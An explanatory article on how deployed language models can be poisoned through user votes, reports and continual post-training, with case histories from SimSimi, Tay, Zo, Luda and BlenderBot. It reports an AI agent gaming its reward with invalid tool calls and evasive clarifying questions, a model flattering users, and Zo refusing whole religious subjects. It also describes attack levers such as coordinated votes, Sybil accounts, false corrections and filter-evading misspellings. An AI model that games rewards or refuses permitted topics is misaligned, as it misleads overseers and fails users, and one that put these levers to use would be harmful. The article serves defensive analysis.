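# Poisoning deployed models through user feedback and continual post-training

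## How a deployed model learns from the people who use it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes its answers from billions of stored numbers called weights. Training sets these weights before release, and for many products training continues afterwards. The developer collects some of what people type, rate, report and accept, trains the model on it, and releases the new version to everybody. Repeating this process is called continual post-training. It lets the developer fix faults that laboratory tests missed, but it also lets members of the public, some of whom have different aims from the developer, supply part of the training data.

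User feedback here means anything users do that a developer turns into a training signal, such as rating or reporting a response, keeping or rejecting an edit, or sending an irritated follow-up message.

### From one question to a new version

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a common painkiller is safe for cats, finds the answer vague and presses thumbs-down. The service stores the question, the answer and the vote, but the model's weights have not changed yet.

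The developer then decides which data it may use and which it wants to use. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from its services for individuals unless the user opts out, and it does not train on business customers' data by default. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the entire conversation may still be used for training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar rule. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation behind a vote for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. Removing the link protects privacy, but it may also make it harder to notice afterwards that many votes came from one account.

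The developer picks a subset of the stored exchanges, strips out some personal information and attaches labels (for the cat question, perhaps "bad answer"). It then trains a candidate model on this data and tests it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks in order: automated tests of maths, coding and chat; conversations in which staff judge how the candidate feels to use; safety tests; and a trial with a small number of users. If the results look good, the candidate replaces the old version for everyone. The whole cycle is called an update round.

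Votes can serve as training data, and OpenAI also looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates during the trial before deciding whether to release the candidate. An organised group could in principle influence both what the candidate learns and whether it is released, although in the trial only the votes of members who happen to be in the test group would count.

### Explicit and implicit signals

An explicit signal is feedback a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a spam report. An implicit signal is one the developer infers from behaviour, such as keeping a suggested edit, sending an annoyed reply or coming back the next day. Researchers draw the line in different places. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the heart reaction to a Meta AI message implicit, but it is explicit by the definition above because a user has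 to hold down the message and choose the heart.

Explicit feedback is scarce, with only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages getting a heart, but ordinary conversation contains much more feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) went through 109 conversations message by message and found that more than half of what users wrote in later turns was feedback on the previous answer. They sorted it into rephrased requests, errors pointed out without a correction, errors pointed out with a correction, requests for something missing, and praise, which was rare.

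These messages are hard to use as feedback because a person or program has to decide what each one means. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to sort users' messages into positive, negative and no feedback, it agreed with the human labels 55% of the time. Newer models would probably do better. But even correctly sorted praise can be a bad training signal. In one of the two public chat collections that Liu and colleagues studied, many of the prompts that drew praise came from users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. A developer who simply trained the model towards praised answers would weaken its refusals, even if no attacker were involved.

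The developer's choice of signal also matters a good deal. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue (2023)* compares several signals from a deployed chatbot. Favouring messages that got a reply produced the most controversial chatbot of those compared, possibly because people reply to provocation. Favouring messages that drew long and joyful replies cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

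### How a reaction changes the weights

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer takes a question and a good response, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write that response, word by word. OpenAI uses ideal responses from people and existing models. A developer can also use the model's responses from conversations that users liked as examples to imitate.

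Preference tuning needs only users' reactions to responses. It makes the responses people preferred more likely and those they disliked less likely. Suppose a model has only two answers to a question, A and B, and gives each half the time. When a user upvotes A, training adjusts the weights slightly, which might raise the chance of A from 50% to 55%. Four more upvotes might raise it to 59%, 63%, 67% and then 69%.

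These invented figures follow from a simple update rule. Let *s* be the gap between the model's internal scores for A and B, so that the chance of A is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Each upvote on A adds 0.4 × (1 − chance of A) to *s*, where 0.4 is a step size that the developer chooses. Each downvote on B adds 0.4 × (chance of A). If the model gives A only 1% of the time, the user needs about a hundred tries to see it, and an upvote then raises its chance to only 1.5%. Downvoting B, which the model gives almost every time, has almost no effect. Votes therefore change a model most where its answer is already uncertain, and they can hardly move it towards an answer it never gives.

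In a real update, other people's votes in the same batch change the same weights and may outweigh one person's. But the model uses those weights to answer every question, so a push towards A on one question also shifts its answers to similar ones.

Implicit signals need an extra step because the developer has to convert behaviour into a number. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified example from Cursor, a code editor whose model proposes edits as the programmer types. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. Cursor's actual formula is more complicated, but even under this simple one, a single insincere acceptance cancels the penalty from three honest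 rejections.

When only one message in a thousand gets a vote, many developers use past votes to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a response. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so a vote influences answers that nobody voted on. The reward model also learns whatever tends to accompany approval. At Meta, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart, and a chatbot that researchers trained heavily to earn hearts started saying goodbye for no reason.

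Developers usually combine user votes with other rewards, such as those for correctness, safety and helpfulness. The weight they give the votes limits how far votes can push the model. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company blames a combination of changes for this behaviour and thinks the vote data probably amplified it. There are no reports that anyone organised the votes.

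### Updates every few months and updates every few hours

Developers have traditionally updated deployed models in batches. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the model's first year, and Jain describes a new release every few months as normal for the industry. Updates can also be nearly continuous. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can ship a new version of its coding agent as often as every five hours. *OpenClaw-RL (2026)*, a research framework, goes further by training personal assistants on repeated questions, corrections and explicit feedback while people are using them.

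Cursor updates its model quickly because its training methods work best on on-policy data, meaning data generated by the same version of the model that is being trained. After each change to the weights, the existing user reactions are to an older version, so the developer needs new ones. A fast cycle also lets an attacker see the effect of an attempt on the same day, rather than after months as in a batch cycle.

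### What counts as poisoning

Poisoning is supplying training data intended to make a model behave in a way that the supplier wants and the developer does not. Many users who sincerely enjoy flattery may make a model worse, but they aren't poisoning it, because they don't intend to change how it behaves. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use the word for any attack on the training or fine-tuning phase. They distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure itself. Users of a deployed product can only carry out data poisoning.

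People confuse poisoning with attacks that don't change the model's weights. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes them from poisoning by what the attacker controls.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Do the weights change? | Who sees the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning through user feedback | Part of the training data | Yes | Everyone, after the next release |
| Jailbreak | Their own messages to the model | No | The attacker, in that session |
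| Planted instruction | A page or document that the model reads | No | Whoever's model reads it |
| False web page | A page that a search-connected assistant finds | No | Whoever asks about that subject |

A jailbreak is a message that gets a model to bypass its restrictions, for instance by answering a question it would normally refuse. A planted instruction, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, is text in a web page or document that the model treats as a command when it opens the page for a user. A false web page contains an untrue claim but no command, and the model repeats the claim.

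False web pages are the problem most often confused with model poisoning. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, though Claude was not. Schneier on Security, the blog that spread the story, titled its post *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), but it's very unlikely that training was involved, because OpenAI and Google would have had to train new models on the page and release them in under 24 hours. Live search explains the result much better. It also explains why, when Germain added a line saying the page was not satire, the assistants seemed for a while to treat it as more credible. A search-connected assistant can stop repeating a false page once the page drops out of its results, while a poisoned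 model keeps the behaviour until somebody retrains or replaces it.

These categories can overlap. If a user jailbreaks a model, upvotes the forbidden answer, and the developer trains on that vote, the jailbreak becomes poisoning, or at least has the same effect if the user voted only because the answer pleased them. A false web page can also poison a future model if developers scrape it for training data, though this happens through the open web rather than user feedback.

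### What an attacker may want, and what a user controls

The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything, out of spite or protest. It is also the aim a developer's ordinary tests are most likely to catch, because those tests measure general ability.

Attacks with narrower aims, such as making the model assert one false thing, are harder to see. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) used feedback to make test models describe an imaginary animal as real, repeat invented financial news and write insecure code, with no noticeable drop on a standard benchmark. Some companies clearly want models to favour their products. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain cites a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "what is the best…" questions drew on a blog post where a company had ranked itself first. Those companies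 influence answers through search, and votes would be another way to do it.

Another attacker may want to weaken refusals so that the model helps with things its developer forbids. Feedback from honest users already pushes the model in that direction. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals, because people seldom react to a refusal with a heart.

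A user can pursue any of these aims through prompts, votes, reports and multiple accounts. Prompts set the subject and make some answers likelier than others. Votes determine whether training makes an answer more or less likely. Reports may affect different models. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its usage rules, so false flagging (reporting good content as abusive or abusive content as good) would target those models. Where the developer limits or discounts each person's contribution, one party can gain more influence by running many accounts that pose as separate people (Sybil accounts).

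The timing of votes also affects the poisoned share, which is the percentage of examples in a training round that are poisoned. A thousand poisoned votes make up 1% of a round of 100,000 examples if they all fall in that round, but 0.1% of each round if they are spread evenly over ten rounds of that size. The absolute number of poisoned examples is a thousand in both cases, so it helps to keep the two measures separate.

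An ordinary user cannot write the model's response. In the formal set-up of Hillel and colleagues, the user picks the prompt and the vote, and the model always writes the response. Much of the earlier research on poisoning preference data let the attacker control both the prompt and the response, so its results tend to overstate what an ordinary user can achieve.

It is less clear how much protection this limit gives. Models follow instructions, so a user can often get the model to produce a particular sentence and then vote for it. Some training methods also weaken the limit. Liu and colleagues tested one in which a stronger model rewrites a bad answer using the user's complaint, and the developer then trains on the rewrite. Under that method, a user who submits a false "correction" would help write the response that the model learns to imitate.

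## Earlier chatbots that learned from their users

Users of SimSimi, a chatbot that the South Korean studio ISMaker launched in 2002, write its answers, whereas ChatGPT users can vote on answers but not write them. Microsoft, Scatter Lab and Meta later released chatbots that learned from the public, or seemed to, and some ran into trouble within days. In several of these cases, it is doubtful that users changed any weights, although people usually describe them all as trolls corrupting a machine. An operator who mistakes the cause of such a failure will fix the wrong part of the system.

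### SimSimi, whose users write its replies

Users teach SimSimi by typing in a question and the reply it should give. SimSimi stores the pair and may give that reply when somebody else types something similar. *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform* (Song, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which has a co-author from SimSimi's developer, reports that the chatbot was choosing among 141.6 million such pairs by comparing them with the user's message. A taught reply therefore takes effect without any training. It is also easy to undo in principle, because the operator can delete one pair without affecting the others, whereas nobody can reliably remove a single learned reply from a model's weights.

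SimSimi, which knew no Thai at first, became a craze in Thailand in early 2012. According to Fierce Network's *Who is responsible for the actions of a self-learning artificial intelligence (AI)?*, early users taught it to chat quite well within a few weeks, and they were just as keen to teach it swearing and insults about politicians. Thai journalist Saiyasombut (2012) reports in *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms* that a culture ministry official complained about the swearing on 2 February, and that by 4 February a minister was threatening to prosecute users who posted libellous replies, even ones SimSimi had generated.

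PRI (2012) reported that the developer agreed to erase a list of Thai curse words. Under pressure from two ministries, the developer eventually withdrew Thai altogether, and SimSimi answered every Thai sentence with "I have no response". The developer made this change itself, though later accounts often call it a government ban. Users who asked in English about the prime minister or her brother could still get the insults.

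In Ireland in 2017, pupils, or at least people who knew them, taught SimSimi abusive replies to children's names, and anyone who typed in a name could read the replies. TheJournal.ie's *What is SimSimi and how has it been used* (2017) reported that one mother who complained was told to wait 15 days. She could delete some of the replies herself, but beyond a certain number each deletion cost $1. The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users* reported that SimSimi was by then the most downloaded app in the country. The developer suspended access in Ireland, and every message from there got the reply "I do not talk in Ireland for a while".

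The Irish case illustrates why the poisoned share of the data and the absolute number of poisoned examples can lead to opposite conclusions about the risk. Thousands of users have probably taught SimSimi a reply to "hello", so one more makes little difference. If five classmates each teach it an insult about a girl whose name nobody else has typed, those five replies are a negligible fraction of the database but all of SimSimi's replies about her. A small group can dominate a rare subject without fake accounts or much effort, and the person concerned may never find out.

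In April 2018, SimSimi's developer also suspended the app in Brazil after accusations that it was sending children sexual language, bullying messages and death threats. The developer said the suspension was inevitable.

Filtering words is a milder remedy than leaving a country, but it has worked poorly. Song and colleagues examined 40,152 English message-reply pairs that users had taught SimSimi. Ten other users had judged each pair, and about 25% of the pairs counted as offensive. The researchers also examined 6.25 million exchanges from ordinary chat, in which SimSimi's filter blocked about 319,000 messages. Users soon retried roughly 8% of these with a slightly different spelling, and about 74% of the retries got a real answer. These users were chatting rather than teaching, but the same misspellings would presumably get a taught reply past a word list too.

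SimSimi's developer can at least trace a bad reply to its source. On the app's App Store page, the developer promises to act against accounts that create content other users report.

### Three explanations for Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the personality of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. The company took Tay offline about 16 hours and 96,000 tweets later because the chatbot had denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler and called for a race war. Users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan had joined in provoking it, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*.

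On 25 March 2016 Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability that the company had overlooked despite its filters, user studies and stress tests. He did not say what the vulnerability was.

Tay may have repeated text on command, imitated what people had recently written to it, or learned from their messages through training. Most accounts do not distinguish between these possibilities. Repeating text on command affects only that tweet, while imitation can last as long as the bot keeps the messages it copies. Only training changes the model's weights.

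Tay's "repeat after me" command is well documented. It made Tay tweet whatever the user wrote next. BuzzFeed News describes a user who tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark, got a polite refusal, and then used the command. Tay had some protection on sensitive subjects, including canned answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, but the command bypassed it. A filter that checks only what a bot composes is not much use if the bot also posts text supplied by users.

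On his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, examined the Twitter threads behind Tay's worst tweets and repeatedly found the "repeat after me" command. The one offensive tweet he found without it was milder than the others. Thomas also argued that the command was a leftover rule from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot, which Microsoft had failed to remove. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* endorses his argument, but Microsoft has not confirmed it, and it remains unclear whether the company built the command in or Tay picked it up some other way.

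Some of the other tweets look more like imitation. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) describes a user who tweeted at Tay that Jews were probably behind the 9/11 attacks, though he wasn't sure. Tay soon tweeted the same claim without the doubt. Fortune (2016) described Tay as designed to repeat users' statements to engage other people, and WGBH's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) gave much the same description. Microsoft told eWeek only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". A bot can imitate people in this way without any training, by storing recent messages and reusing one that seems to fit, much as SimSimi does. The operator can stop this by deleting the stored messages.

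Microsoft has not said whether it trained Tay on users' tweets during those 16 hours. It did say that Tay learned. Kati London, one of its researchers, told BuzzFeed News so before the launch, and the company's first comment on the offensive tweets included the words "As it learns". But companies use "learn" loosely. IBTimes UK reported that Tay's website said chatting made Tay smarter "so the experience can be more personalized for you", and a bot can personalise its replies by remembering facts about one user without changing for anybody else. Microsoft was more specific about the data it had used before the launch, which, according to Hobson, was mainly public text that its staff had anonymised, cleaned and filtered, along with material by writers who included improvisational comedians.

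Security researchers nevertheless treat Tay as a standard example of poisoning. According to an entry in MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, attackers used the echo command to skew Tay's dataset until Tay produced racist language unprompted with innocent users (reproduced in PromptRiskDB). An earlier version of the catalogue, the Adversarial Threat Matrix, cites Lee's apology as its source on Tay, but Lee wrote about a vulnerability and did not mention a skewed dataset.

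The best evidence that Tay was trained on users' tweets is that it sometimes gave appalling answers to plain questions. When a user asked whether the Holocaust happened, Tay replied that it was made up. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses this exchange. Training on users' tweets would explain the answer, but so would a stored message from another user that Tay reused, or a piece of Holocaust denial that got through Microsoft's filters before the launch. Telling these explanations apart would have required asking Tay the same neutral question from a new account before and after the abuse, with all stored messages wiped, which nobody outside Microsoft could do.

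Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March while testing it. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis, then got stuck in a loop and sent the same message several times a second until the company took it down again. This second appearance was too short and too odd to show whether users had changed the model's weights. Tay is therefore a weak precedent for weight poisoning, because although users clearly got it to publish terrible things, most of the worst ones probably didn't require training on their messages.

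### Zo, Xiaoice and the cost of avoiding subjects

In December 2016 Microsoft released a successor, Zo, first on the messaging app Kik, where most of a chatbot's messages go to one person instead of being public as on Twitter. Microsoft also tried to keep Zo away from contentious subjects, but in July 2017 Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter, during a conversation about healthcare, that the Quran was violent. That month it also told Business Insider that Windows was spyware. Zo could have made either remark without an attacker's influence, since both opinions are easy to find in public text.

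A year later Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin of Quartz found that Zo had the opposite fault. It refused to continue when she mentioned the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, whether her comments were friendly, hostile or neutral, but it was willing to discuss Christianity. The restriction may well have spared Microsoft some bad publicity, but it mainly disadvantaged Muslim and Jewish users, who could not mention their own scriptures without the bot refusing to continue.

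Before Tay and Zo, Microsoft launched a related chatbot, Xiaoice, in China in 2014. By the time Tay failed, people had held more than 40 million conversations with Xiaoice, apparently without a major incident. That record may have given Microsoft false confidence, because good behavior with one public on one platform doesn't show how a bot will respond to another public that is trying to break it.

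In 2017 Tencent, which runs the Chinese messaging service QQ, took the chatbots Xiaoice and BabyQ offline after both had given politically unwelcome answers. Xiaoice had reportedly said that its dream was to go to America. Afterwards it avoided politically sensitive terms, so users could no longer discuss those subjects with it. There is no public evidence that users had taught the bots these answers, and a model trained on ordinary people's writing could easily have produced them without such teaching.

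### Luda and the messages behind it

Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched a chatbot called Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. The company had built it from billions of messages couples had exchanged on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. More than 750,000 people tried it within three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers. It soon told them that lesbians were creepy and that priority seats for pregnant women were disgusting, as Lee (2021) recounts in *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*. Scatter Lab first replied that it filtered certain keywords and that Luda only needed more training. The company suspended the service on 12 January 2021.

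Some users drew Luda into sexual conversations and explained online how they had "trained" it to take part. Steering a chatbot within one conversation, as a jailbreak does, does not change its weights, and there is no good public evidence that Luda's users did more than that. Luda's hateful remarks could have come from the private messages it was built on, in which case blocking the trolls would not have stopped the remarks.

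In April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab for using those messages without proper consent. This was a failure in how the company had collected its data, separate from Luda's insults.

### Meta plans for hostile users

By 2022, developers releasing chatbots had Tay in mind. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), who built *BlenderBot 3* at Meta, cite Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. They still wanted to train the bot on conversations with the public, because paid test users are expensive and may not want the same things as real users.

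Meta's researchers planned to limit what a hostile user could change, and how soon. They describe the bot as learning continually, but explain in a footnote that they would train it in successive large batches and not update it while people were using it. They opened it only to adults in the United States. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and say whether a bad one was off-topic, nonsensical, rude or spam-like. Meta had also developed algorithms to separate helpful feedback from trolling before using any of it for training.

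Before chatting, each user had to tick a box acknowledging that the bot was likely to make offensive statements and promising not to provoke them on purpose, according to Input's *Meta stands by its occasionally racist chatbot*. The pledge probably stopped nobody who came to cause trouble, but honest users learned what to expect and were asked to report what they saw.

Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 wrote offensive and false things almost as soon as it launched. It told a Wall Street Journal reporter that Donald Trump "will always be" president, and over the first weekend people posted other bad replies on Twitter. Meta's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3*, had reported that people flagged 0.16% of the bot's replies as rude or inappropriate. Meta published that figure on the day of the launch, so it can hardly reflect how the bot behaved once the wider public was trying to provoke it. Even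 if the rate had held, a million messages would have included 1,600 flagged ones.

Meta trained BlenderBot in batches, so users could not yet have changed its weights during that first weekend. Outsiders cannot rule out that explanation for Tay's bad replies. BlenderBot's bad replies came from what Meta had trained into the model before the launch, from what a user had just typed, or from web pages that the bot had looked up. Input's reporter thought that BlenderBot got a little better as the conversation went on. The weights did not change during the conversation, so any improvement came from the conversation itself. Such an impression is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has learned anything lasting.

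Meta kept BlenderBot running. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called some of the replies painful to see but defended public trials as necessary. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations and intended to use them to improve the bot. Poisoned conversations could still affect the next version, but Meta had time to inspect the data before using it.

The table lists what users could influence in each case and what the operator did about the trouble.

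| Case | Users' lever | Time until trouble | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSimi, Thailand, 2012 | Writing replies | A few weeks | Developer withdrew Thai |
| SimSimi, Ireland, 2017 | Writing replies about named children | Unknown | Developer suspended access |
| SimSimi, Brazil, 2018 | Writing replies | Unknown | Developer suspended the app |
| Tay, 2016 | Echo command; probably imitation; training unproven | Less than 16 hours | Microsoft deleted tweets, then shut it down |
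| Zo, 2016–2019 | Conversation; lasting effect unproven | About seven months | Microsoft blocked whole subjects |
| Xiaoice and BabyQ on QQ, 2017 | Conversation; teaching unproven | Unknown | Tencent took both offline; Xiaoice later avoided politics |
| Luda, 2020–2021 | Steering a conversation; lasting effect unproven | Within weeks | Scatter Lab suspended it |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Votes and comments for later batches | Days, before any training on users | Meta kept it online and collected reports |

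## Finding where user signals enter training

Meta could rule out user training as the cause of BlenderBot's first bad replies because its own staff decided when to train on user data. Anyone who runs a system that learns from the public, or has to judge one, needs to know the same about every signal the system collects. A useful inventory records, for each signal:

- who can send it, and whether they need an account;
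- which model learns from it (the main model, a reward model, a filter or a safety classifier);
- how much the developer magnifies it, by over-representing it in the data or giving it a high weight;
- which other data and tests could outweigh it;
- how soon it reaches other users, and whether staff can still trace it to an account by then.

Few developers have published enough for an outsider to fill this in. Meta and Cursor come closest.

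### Hearts at Meta

In Han and colleagues' experiments, users' hearts on Meta AI's messages first entered training as labels for a reward model. Each of the million training examples contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest prompt, and the response. The label was 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not, so a user who did nothing supplied a negative label.

At one heart per thousand messages, a random sample of a million messages would have included about 1,000 hearts. Meta raised the number to 100,000, or 10% of the training set. If it used each heart once, it needed about 100 million messages to find that many, and a single insincere heart's share of the training set was a hundred times its share of the traffic. Oversampling is a sensible way to train on a rare signal, but it makes traffic figures understate how much one heart counts.

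Meta then used this reward model, along with two others for helpfulness and safety, to train the main model, a version of Llama. The main model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured the one with the highest score. The helpfulness and safety rewards had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Meta gave the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and tested each resulting model on at least a million live prompts.

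| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (baseline) | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The 28% rise, from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280, is very unlikely to be chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million messages. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the higher weight sometimes responded to gibberish by repeatedly saying goodbye.

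Hearts can also influence which models Meta releases. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score predicted the change in the live heart rate with a correlation of 0.95. Han and colleagues therefore suggest blocking releases that score badly, alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. That is reasonable as long as users give hearts sincerely. But if an organised group had skewed the reward model, the skew would affect both training and this release check.

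Meta took the prompts for the heart training, and some of those for the helpfulness training, from real use. People who never react to anything can therefore still supply prompts for training, so an inventory that listed only hearts would be incomplete.

Meta kept some data that it knew was hostile or worked against safety. Han and colleagues tried using a lightweight safety classifier to remove examples that taught the reward model to score proper refusals poorly, but this barely helped. They decided against major filtering, partly to avoid introducing unforeseen biases, and relied on the safety reward to correct the problem.

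However, Meta trained the model on three tasks side by side, each with its own prompts. The safety reward scored answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful content, while the heart reward scored answers to prompts from real users. Good behaviour may well carry over from one set to the other, but the rise in safety violations suggests that it did not carry over completely. The safety prompts would probably not cover a campaign to make the chatbot recommend one brand of phone.

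### Accepted edits and annoyed replies at Cursor

Cursor's edit-suggestion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain says that releasing a new version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. About 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time, although Tab doesn't show a suggestion for every request. Training on accepted and rejected suggestions produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

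Some user signals may never affect the main model. Jain cites a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a small separate model to decide whether to show a suggestion. Its 11 inputs included the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid the suggestion if the model's score was below 15%. Outsiders don't know what GitHub trained this filter to predict, but Jain's best guess is whether the user would accept the suggestion. If so, people who deliberately rejected suggestions could have stopped Copilot from showing suggestions in some situations, without changing what the main model could write.

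Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer jobs, such as editing several files and running commands. In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor converts billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no serious regression. Jackson and colleagues (March 2026) don't publish the reward formula, but they report that in a live comparison of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, so Cursor can measure both behaviours.

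Composer learned to exploit two faults in the reward formula. It reads files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer could avoid a penalty on a task it was likely to fail by issuing one. Training reinforced this habit until Cursor began counting invalid tool calls as failures. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of interactions in which it made any edits fell until staff noticed and changed the formula.

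Neither case involved an attacker, but both show that an inventory should cover the data a pipeline discards, because discarding one kind of outcome changes what the model learns from the remaining examples.

### What the large chatbot companies may use

Most companies describe their pipelines less fully than Meta and Cursor do, so their terms of use are the best public guide to what might enter training. Stanford CIS, the university's internet law centre, reported that a Stanford study of privacy policies found six leading US developers feeding users' inputs back into their models. Anthropic had recently made this change, and its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow it. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, points out that the company had previously trained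 only on the chats of users who opted in, whereas the new policy requires them to opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) likewise allows training on users' data unless they opt out.

The table compares the rules for consumers. It draws on the OpenAI and Anthropic pages cited earlier, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a statement by Meta about its training data, and help pages for the chatbot Grok from its maker, xAI (2025), and the social network X. The information on Meta's handling of feedback comes from *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025).

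| Company | When it may train on consumer chats | What a rating adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unless the user opts out; never on Temporary Chats | The whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | If the user's setting allows it; safety-flagged chats may train its safeguards | The whole conversation |
| Google | While the Keep Activity setting is on | With the setting off, the last 24 hours of chats |
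| Meta | On a rolling, ongoing basis | Facebook collects feedback on its AI, according to Naidu |
| xAI, Grok's own app and site | Unless the user opts out | The feedback, even after an opt-out |
| X, Grok on X | Unless the user opts out; public posts too | The conversation, even after an opt-out |

These terms describe what the companies are allowed to do, and the companies may train on much less than that. Several details still matter for estimating who could poison such a system.

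Users who opt out of training can generally still contribute to it by rating responses. This also applies to some business customers. Anthropic does not train on their chats by default, but according to its *Is my data used for training*, it may do so when someone at the customer's company presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The people who send ratings and the people who have agreed to training are therefore different groups, and an operator should count them separately.

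Some contributors have no account. xAI may keep what logged-out visitors type, and some of those outside the EU and the UK cannot opt out of training. Per-account limits on votes or conversations don't restrict these contributors.

The text may come from someone other than the person chatting. When a Gemini user sends feedback with Keep Activity off, Google may also collect the files and connected-app data in the past day's chats. If someone had emailed that user a document full of planted claims, Google could collect it with the feedback. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services, but anything the user copies into the chat can still be included. Meta says in its notice about business chats that messages to businesses that use its AI to reply may help improve that AI, so a shop's customers may also contribute text.

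Anthropic removes user IDs from ordinary chats as well as votes, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* Removing IDs can make an attack harder to trace. The company also says it doesn't combine a person's feedback with their other conversations. Google disconnects chats from accounts before outside reviewers see them. An operator who wants to limit each person's influence has to apply the limit before removing IDs, or replace each ID with a random code that still shows which votes came from the same person.

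### Products announced in late 2026

Smaller companies can now buy this kind of training. Inc. Russia reported that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, had raised $45 million for a platform that retrains customers' copies of open models on feedback from those customers' staff and software. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, uses it for the finer points of contract analysis. Trajectory's founders say that people stay in control of the training. A company that buys this training will usually have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so each user supplies a larger share of the data, but the company also knows who most of them are.

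Feedback can reach other users without any training. Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* describes a demonstration in which a user complained that an AI sales assistant's count of orders looked too high. A language model used the complaint and the assistant's working to draft a note with a question about whether test orders should count. A staff member answered the question and approved the note as a rule. When a different user asked about another period, the assistant looked up the rule and correctly answered 5,451 instead of 5,734. This isn't poisoning in the sense used here, because the model's weights didn't change, but a false rule would mislead other users in much the same way. Such a rule would be easy to delete, though, like a taught reply in SimSimi.

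### Why learning from users widens the attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of places where an outsider can try to influence it. The argument that learning from deployment makes it larger has three premises:

1. The system takes in material from people whom the developer doesn't know and cannot assume to be honest.
2. Training stores some effect of that material in the weights, where it remains after the session ends.
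3. The developer then gives the changed model to other people.

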